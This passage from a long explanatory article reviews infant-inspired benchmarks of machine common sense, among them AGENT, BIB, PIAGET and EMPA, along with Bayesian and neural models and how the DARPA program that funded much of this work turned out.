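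For comparison, 300 adults rated a quarter of the test trials. When Shu and colleagues averaged the ratings, the surprising video had the higher surprise rating in every pair. The table shows the accuracy of a single person, which is a fairer comparison with a model.

| | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 91% | 92% | 87% | 91% |
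| **Familiar kinds of trial** | | | | | |
| BIPaCK | 99% | 97% | 90% | 95% | 96% |
| ToMnet-G | 84% | 98% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| **New variant of a familiar scenario** | | | | | |
| BIPaCK | 98% | 97% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ToMnet-G | 75% | 66% | 69% | 48% | 65% |
| **New scenario** | | | | | |
| BIPaCK | 98% | 95% | 87% | 92% | 94% |
| ToMnet-G | 71% | 65% | 73% | 75% | 71% |

ToMnet-G nearly matched people on the kinds of trial it had been trained on, but partly by using shortcuts. In two of the four goal-preference variants, the agent always avoids the object behind the harder obstacle. ToMnet-G scored 100% on both by learning that pattern, but only 57% and 67% on the other two, where the pattern doesn't help. When Shu and colleagues left the walk-through-the-wall variant out of training, the network's accuracy on it fell to 5%, far below chance, because it had learned to expect short paths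 but not that walls block them.

Shu and colleagues concluded that a model needs some representation of how agents plan, whether built in or learned. The evidence supports this for networks trained only on AGENT, but less strongly for networks with broader training, which they suggested as a way to improve generalization. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, wanted to test their own network on AGENT, but the benchmark's release did not include the model code. They tried to rebuild the models from Shu and colleagues' paper, struggled to reproduce the results, and knew of no other paper that had used the benchmark.

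### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Researchers at New York University, also funded by DARPA's program, built a different test at about the same time. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses simple shapes that move around a grid seen from above. A model processes eight familiarization videos of an agent and then has to score an unexpected ending as more surprising than an expected one. Like AGENT, BIB has tasks about preferences, efficiency and obstacles. It also has tasks about tools and about whether a preference belongs to one agent or to all of them. In the tool task, an agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around its goal, and should stop fetching the key when the barrier is no longer in the way.

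The 28,000 training episodes present the parts of these tasks separately. For instance, some show an agent traveling to a single object, and others show an agent choosing between two objects right beside it, but none show an agent traveling to the object it prefers. A model has to combine the two in the test.

Three neural networks learned the training tasks well but failed most of the new ones. Two of them usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third learned which location the agent preferred instead of which object, and scored 26% on preferences because the objects swap places in the test. All three did well at predicting efficient paths, but two of them predicted efficient paths even for agents that had always taken pointless detours.

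BIB's designers intended it for infants as well as machines. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos to 58 eleven-month-olds over Zoom while the parents kept their eyes closed. The infants looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object for the other one, though this result was only just statistically significant. They also looked longer when an efficient agent took a needless detour. A smaller first experiment had also found both effects.

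On the other four tasks, the infants showed no reliable difference. The displays may explain some of these failures. In the task with two agents, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, and its novelty may have held the infants' attention. In the tool task, the infants had never seen or handled anything like the key. Stojnić and colleagues concluded that infants expect efficiency even from agents that have been inefficient, because looking times in the inefficient-agent task did not differ significantly from those in the efficient-agent task. This is weak support, since the infants showed no significant surprise in the inefficient-agent task itself.

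A made-up model with a surprise score of zero for everything matched the infants' looking times better than the networks did, partly because the infants' own preferences were slight. A model with a perfect score on BIB would succeed on several tasks that the infants failed, which complicates the use of BIB as a measure of infant-like understanding.

### A Bayesian solution

Tenenbaum's team came close to a perfect score with HBToM, a probabilistic model presented in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). The model learns two things about each agent from the familiarization videos, one of which is the object the agent prefers. If the model starts with no information about an agent's preference and the agent goes to the blue object all eight times, a simple version of this calculation puts the chance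 of blue next time at 90%. For a new agent, the estimate is still 50%.

The other is how efficient the agent is, which the model represents with a number $\beta$. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. Take a choice between two routes that cost 5 and 7. With $\beta = 1$, the agent takes the shorter one 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ it picks at random. An agent that keeps taking detours lowers the model's estimate of $\beta$, so further detours are no longer surprising.

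The table compares HBToM with the best of the three original networks on each task and with two later networks. *Comparing Intuitions About Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) used a video transformer. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE, a network that represents the agent, objects and barriers as a graph of their spatial relations.

| Task | Best original network | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
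|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% | 99.7% |
| Preferences of different agents | 50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% | 99.2% |
| Inaccessible goal | 81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficiency: the old path is now a detour | 99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| Efficiency: a detour that takes the same time | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Efficiency: an irrational agent | 73.8% | 34.1% | 85.7% | 96.6% |
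| Tool: no barrier | 99.7% | 97.9% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Tool: barrier not in the way | 78.2% | 91.9% | 52.4% | 97.0% |
| Tool: barrier around the goal | 62.9% | 64.2% | 83.5% | 99.7% |

HBToM is the only model that does well on every task. Each network does badly on some tasks, and its successes on others can be misleading. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE without episodes about removable barriers, its average on the tool tasks rose from 71.5% to 80.4%. A network that ignores barriers and expects the agent to head straight for its goal is right whenever the barrier doesn't matter. Hein and Diepold found that their transformer matched infants better than the earlier networks did but tended to exploit quirks of the training data.

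### How much of the answer do the designers supply?

The obvious objection to these Bayesian models is that their designers build in much of the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rules of BIB's world into HBToM, including how agents move, what each move costs and how keys and locks work. The model also removes any object the agent can't reach from its list of possible goals, which nearly gives it the answer to the inaccessible-goal task. And it receives the positions of agents and objects directly instead of finding them in the video. Stojnić and colleagues point out that videos don't label which shapes are agents and which are objects.

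Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their comparison partly because it measures surprise differently. The networks use their prediction error. HBToM uses classifiers, which its designers tuned on artificial data similar to the test, to combine three measures: how much its beliefs about the goal change, how much its beliefs about efficiency change, and how badly the observations fit. Such classifiers learn from both plausible and implausible examples, while BIB's training set contains only expected behaviour.

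However, scene descriptions alone do not explain the gap. IRENE builds its graphs from the layout files that come with BIB's videos, and in AGENT's main results ToMnet-G received the same exact positions and sizes as BIPaCK, yet both networks still did worse. ToMnet-G and BIPaCK measured surprise in much the same way in AGENT, and BIPaCK's advantage on new kinds of trial came mainly from its built-in planner and physics.

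Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that models like theirs take more work to design, and that the work grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. But they argue that the models need little or no training, generalize well within the environment they were designed for, and make judgements that can be explained in terms of goals and preferences people recognize. They also report that a version which extracted the scene from 3D images did about as well on DARPA's edition of BIB. That answers part of the objection about perception, but BIB's shapes are easy to pick out, and a kitchen full of people would be much harder. Shu and colleagues noted the same limitation for BIPaCK, which needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene.

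Later work has tried to have language models do some of the designers' work. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) tests models on household scenes in which two people interact, with part of the story in video and part in text. People answered its questions about beliefs and goals almost perfectly, while the leading multimodal models of the time did not do so reliably. A method that combined inverse planning with language models did significantly better than those models. *AutoToM* (2025) goes further by automating the choice of agent model, which leaves less to build by hand. Its instructions specify, for example, that moving to a place counts as an action but being there does not. The method still assumes that people act on their goals and beliefs.

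Networks that learn social understanding from video alone have made less progress. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and Dillon, 2024) presents eight new tasks as a successor to BIB, which Dillon also helped design. A transformer that beat other data-driven models on an earlier benchmark did poorly on the new tasks. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that handle both images and language fell short of people in intuitive psychology. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than those tested, so this finding may no longer hold.

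## How the program tested its systems and what it delivered

One of the program's evaluation teams developed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Another team included engineers from the technology company CACI and developmental psychologists, including David Moore of Pitzer College and Lisa Oakes of the University of California, Davis. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2022 paper by Moore, Oakes and colleagues, describes the tests they built, called PIAGET (Psychometric Intelligent Agent Graphical Environment and Testbed).

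The program's first evaluation, the 2019 version of *IntPhys*, covered only three ideas about solid objects: that they persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. PIAGET's list has 22 concepts, eight about objects, seven about agents and seven about places. It has fewer concepts about agents than Gunning's original 25 milestones and more about places, such as finding one's way by landmarks. By the time of the paper, the team had built eight violation-of-expectation tasks and expected to have about 40 tasks of all kinds when the program ended.

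### Crossed designs

An overall score shows that a system fails but not why. PIAGET therefore uses crossed designs, a standard tool of experimental psychology in which the tester picks a few features that might matter and tries every combination. The object-permanence task has three features with three values each:

- The object is one the teams could train on, a familiar shape in a new size, or a new shape.
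- It behaves normally, disappears from where it should be, or appears where it shouldn't.
- It slides across the scene at a constant distance, slides while coming closer or moving away, or flies in from offscreen.

That makes 27 combinations. If a system copes with a sliding object but fails when the same object flies in, the movement must be causing the failure. Researchers can also use the design to compare systems with people of different ages. Adults notice an object that appears from nowhere more readily than one that vanishes, while infants do the reverse, so a system's errors could resemble an adult's or an infant's.

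Moore and colleagues generated 50 sets of scenes for each design. The wall colours, floor texture and size of any screens stay the same within a set but change between sets, so that the results don't depend on one particular floor or wall. Some control scenes, in which almost nothing happens, show how often a system calls a scene plausible when it has little to react to.

Training was harder to arrange because the evaluators could not give AI systems the kind of experience with objects that an infant gains in the months before visiting a laboratory. They gave the performer teams software for generating practice scenes. The software produced only plausible scenes and left out some of the shapes, sizes and movements used in the tests. Teams could also train on any other data they liked, so some systems may already have seen objects that the software left out.

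### An object that skips the gap

One task tests spatiotemporal continuity, the principle that objects move along unbroken paths. An object crosses a room, and in half of the trials it vanishes partway and reappears a moment later where it would have been if it had kept moving. The design has 24 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 2).

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Movement | Straight across; straight but coming closer or moving away; tossed in an arc |
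| Event | Plausible; implausible |
| Screens | None; two |
| Object | Available for training; new |

In the trials with screens, both screens lift to show nothing behind them, then come down. The object goes behind the first screen and should be visible in the gap before it goes behind the second. In the implausible version, it never appears in the gap. One of ADEPT's eight scenarios used much the same event.

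On average, the performer teams' systems were more likely to judge a plausible trial implausible when screens hid the object for part of its journey, as a system without object permanence might. They also did worse with tossed objects than with objects moving in straight lines. Moore and colleagues suggest that the systems handled horizontal movement better than vertical, as human adults do. But a tossed object also follows a curve and changes speed, and the task does not separate the effects of these from those of vertical movement. Some systems handled new objects better than other systems did. The paper gives no scores and does not identify the teams, because it is about the tests.

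Every system also mistook plausible scenes for implausible ones more often than the reverse, a bias that Moore and colleagues found in all their evaluations of object understanding up to that point. A test that compares pairs of videos, like ADEPT's, would hide this bias. Suppose a system gives a plausible scene a surprise score of 6 and the matching implausible scene a score of 8. It gets the pair right, but if it labels everything above 5 implausible, it gets the plausible scene wrong when judging it alone. Infant experiments could not reveal the bias either, because they compare looking times and never obtain a verdict on a single event.

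Moore and colleagues do not explain the bias, but the practice scenes may have contributed to it. A system given only plausible scenes for practice has no examples to learn from of how implausible ones differ, and unfamiliar objects and movements are likely to raise its surprise score.

The tests did not require a system to learn about objects for itself. *Detecting Anomalies in Object Appearance and Motion Dynamics* describes a system for the program's surprise tasks. The system tracks the objects, assigns each one a role and then applies rules. PIAGET can show where such a system fails, but a good score would be little evidence of how a child comes to understand objects.

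### From watching to acting

Noticing an impossible event is different from using the same knowledge to get something. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through something solid. Yet two-year-olds, who are much older, reach for the place where a falling object would have landed even when an obstacle should have stopped it. To find out whether machines show a similar gap between noticing and acting, Moore and colleagues turned to tasks in which a system must move around a simulated room to reach a reward.

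In the interactive object permanence test, the system sees the reward disappear behind one of two identical screens on opposite sides of a room. By the time it can move, the reward is out of sight. To succeed, it has to treat the reward as still there, remember which side it was on and go there. The evaluators gave the teams one template scene for each task and a tool for building their own training environments. The evaluators could withhold certain types of objects, agents or places until the test.

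These tasks resemble the problem-solving level in DARPA's call, which had its first target in the third year. If the program began in June 2019 as planned, its third year ended in mid-2022, but in the paper from that November the interactive tasks are still largely future work. The program's end also seems to have been delayed. DARPA's 48-month plan would have ended the program in mid-2023, but the evaluators expected it to end in 2024.

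### The missing final scores

It is unclear how close the teams came to DARPA's targets, because final scores by team do not appear to be public. The call required a written test report for every six-month evaluation, so detailed results should exist. DARPA's program page, *MCS*, describes the program's two strategies but lists no results. Even with the scores, comparing them with the targets would take some judgement. The targets are based on the number of milestones at which a model matches human performance, and Moore and colleagues don't specify what score counts as a match.

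Moore later reviewed the program in a talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he called a post-mortem. In the announcement for the talk, he emphasized the value of psychologists' experimental methods for testing AI and the weaknesses in AI that the program had highlighted. He did not say there whether any team had reached the abilities of an 18-month-old.

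He also discussed the program with the journalist John Markoff in *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Human Centered. According to the episode's description, tools built on large language models lack a baby's ability to generalize to new situations without words or additional training. PIAGET's published findings are not direct evidence for this, since they come from systems built for the program. The description also dates from April 2025, well before the current models.

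### Robots and web readers

The program's most concrete published successes came from robotics. According to DARPA (2022), a team at the University of California, Berkeley trained four-legged robots entirely in simulation, and the robots then crossed varied real terrain by sensing only their own movement and body position. At Oregon State University, a two-legged robot called Cassie learned to walk on a treadmill for several minutes with shifting loads such as sloshing liquid. Before this training, it fell immediately. University of Utah researchers on the Oregon State team developed a learning algorithm for robots with multi-fingered hands. After training only in simulation, a robot using it grasped new real-world objects in more than 93% of attempts, compared with 78% for existing methods. The robots adapted well to new conditions, one of DARPA's aims, but walking and grasping are very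 different from the infant milestones about hidden objects and other people's goals.

The web-reading strand had one team at the University of Washington and two at the University of Southern California. Their projects included a machine-written knowledge base and a method that learned from videos to forecast people's actions up to 30 seconds ahead. Meanwhile, language models were taking over the field. *Evaluating Machine Common Sense via Cloze Testing* (2022) reports that they led on tests of abductive inference (finding the likeliest explanation for a set of observations) and social interaction, two of the five test sets in DARPA's call, but this does not show that they had reached the 80% target. The paper also objects that, without a theory linking scores to common-sense knowledge, improvement usually meant adding parameters and training data. *Context-rich evaluation of machine common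 sense* argues that the tests themselves were too narrow and were suited to an earlier generation of models.

### Tenenbaum's stocktaking

By November 2022, more than three years after the program's planned start, there were so many infant-inspired benchmarks that Tenenbaum's group was working on combining them into a single "baby score". In a talk with colleagues that month, he said that no model worked on more than one of them without retraining, whereas babies handle all of them "out of the box". His own team's models had the same limitation. ADEPT handled objects and BIPaCK handled agents, but neither worked on the other's test. He also said that no machine had reached the level of an 18-month-old, and that none of the models worked outside simulations.

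Infant data was also scarce. Researchers need it to test whether a model behaves like an infant, and Saxe estimated in the same talk that each data point took at least an hour and a half of work. Her laboratory and others were moving the experiments online, with parents running them at home and software called iCatcher working out where the baby was looking. She expected this to be at least 12 times faster, or under eight minutes per data point. Recording babies' everyday lives would be easier still, but Saxe argued that it could not replace experiments. Much of what psychologists know about infants comes from their reactions to things that never happen at home, such as a ball floating in the air.

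### One agent for objects, agents and places

Tenenbaum responded to the growing number of separate models by trying to build one agent that could take many tests. Mansinghka and his students were writing the agent in Gen, a probabilistic programming language. Tenenbaum calls the agent a core agent because it represents objects, agents and places, the three domains that DARPA had chosen from Spelke's list. In a demonstration finished the night before the talk, it explored a simulated space, choosing where to look next and building a three-dimensional model of what it saw. The team was also using the same model to simulate infant physics experiments and, with IBM, to run a real robot. Tenenbaum presented tests on a wider range of physics and agent scenarios as the next step, so the talk does not show whether the core agent had solved the retraining problem.

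A related system had already made progress on perception, the weak point of BIPaCK and HBToM. MIT EECS's *Machines that see the world more like humans do* describes 3DP3, which Nishad Gothoskar, Mansinghka, Tenenbaum and others developed with partial funding from DARPA's program. 3DP3 treats vision as computer graphics in reverse. It looks for an arrangement of objects that would produce the camera image, then works out whether any remaining mismatch is noise or a mistake in the arrangement. It also keeps track of which objects touch, so if another vision system places a bowl slightly above a table, 3DP3 can infer that the bowl is probably resting on the table and correct the bowl's position.

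3DP3 learned an object's shape from five images, while the deep-learning systems in the comparison needed thousands. It located objects more accurately in nearly every case, and its advantage was largest when some objects partly hid others. The comparison tested how well it located objects it had already studied, which is a narrower task than a toddler faces in an unfamiliar room. Mansinghka said that 3DP3 was still far from fast and robust enough for demanding real-time uses.

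### Learning as writing programs

A better core agent would not solve the problem of learning, on which Tenenbaum thought there had been less progress. The talk's fullest example of a learner that writes its own programs was EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), which learns to play video games. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games.

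EMPA assumes that a game consists of types of objects, rules for what happens when they touch, and conditions for winning and losing. It writes its guess about a game as a short program $\theta$ and scores each guess with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid s, a) \propto P(s \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta)$$

Here $s$ is the sequence of game states EMPA has observed and $a$ is the sequence of actions it has taken. A program scores well if it was likely to begin with and if it predicts what happened. Even ten types of object allow more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games, so EMPA has to choose its experiments carefully. It plans how to bring together types of object it has never seen touch, since those contacts reveal the most about the rules. Once it has a good program, it runs the program forwards to predict the results of its actions. It gives itself small rewards for reaching subgoals, such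 as picking up a key, and for moving closer to them.

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and beat people on roughly two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a standard deep-learning system for games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

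The match with people is looser than it sounds, because it allows a tenfold difference in either direction. EMPA also had two large advantages. It received a description of the objects and their positions instead of having to find them on the screen, and it wrote its programs in part of the language in which the games were written. The shared language guaranteed that EMPA could express the right theory, a guarantee that children don't have. Tsividis and colleagues are open about the knowledge they built in. They used Double DQN to estimate how much such knowledge could help, not as a serious account of human learning. EMPA is good evidence that a learner with the right concepts can learn new rules quickly, but it does not show how a learner could acquire those concepts.

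Tenenbaum had a broader proposal for that, which his group calls "the child as hacker". It treats human knowledge as a kind of code and learning as everything a programmer does to improve code, including exploring it for fun. An early step is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis built for his doctorate. DreamCoder practises on problems it is given and on problems it invents. It adds useful pieces of code to its own programming language and trains a neural network on its experience of solving problems. In a drawing task, it started with only the commands to lift or lower a pen, move forward and turn. The drawings it invented were close to scribbles at first, but much more intricate after 20 rounds. Tenenbaum described DreamCoder as a small step. Neither it nor EMPA learned the infant physics that ADEPT's designers had built in.

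### Gopnik and exploration

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn about causes, has put more weight on how children explore. She also took part in the program. In *The Origins of Common Sense in Humans and Machines*, Smith, Kosoy and colleagues (2020) announced a workshop. Its seven organizers, including Gopnik, Tenenbaum and Ullman, were all part of a large DARPA grant. Tenenbaum's topic was tools for reverse-engineering common sense. Gopnik's topic was the idea that children are "MESS-y", meaning that they build models, explore and learn socially, and that common sense emerges from the combination. Her student Eliza Kosoy was to speak about curiosity in children playing through mazes originally designed for AI.

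The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since Gopnik's list also begins with building models, and EMPA depends on exploration. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned experiments with largely random ones, it failed badly on games in which the player has to do several things in the right order before discovering how to win. But EMPA explores within a set of concepts that its designers chose, and it has nobody to learn from. Gopnik attributes more of children's learning to what they do and to the people around them. She has continued to compare children and machines, most recently in the essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).

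Tenenbaum's group has also continued to model its work on how children learn. He is director of science at the MIT Quest for Intelligence, which lists his project with Saxe and Schulz among its research missions. The mission's goals include defining core knowledge and reproducing the learning algorithms that babies use up to 18 months of age, the age DARPA also chose. Its eventual aim is to build robots that can adapt to new situations.
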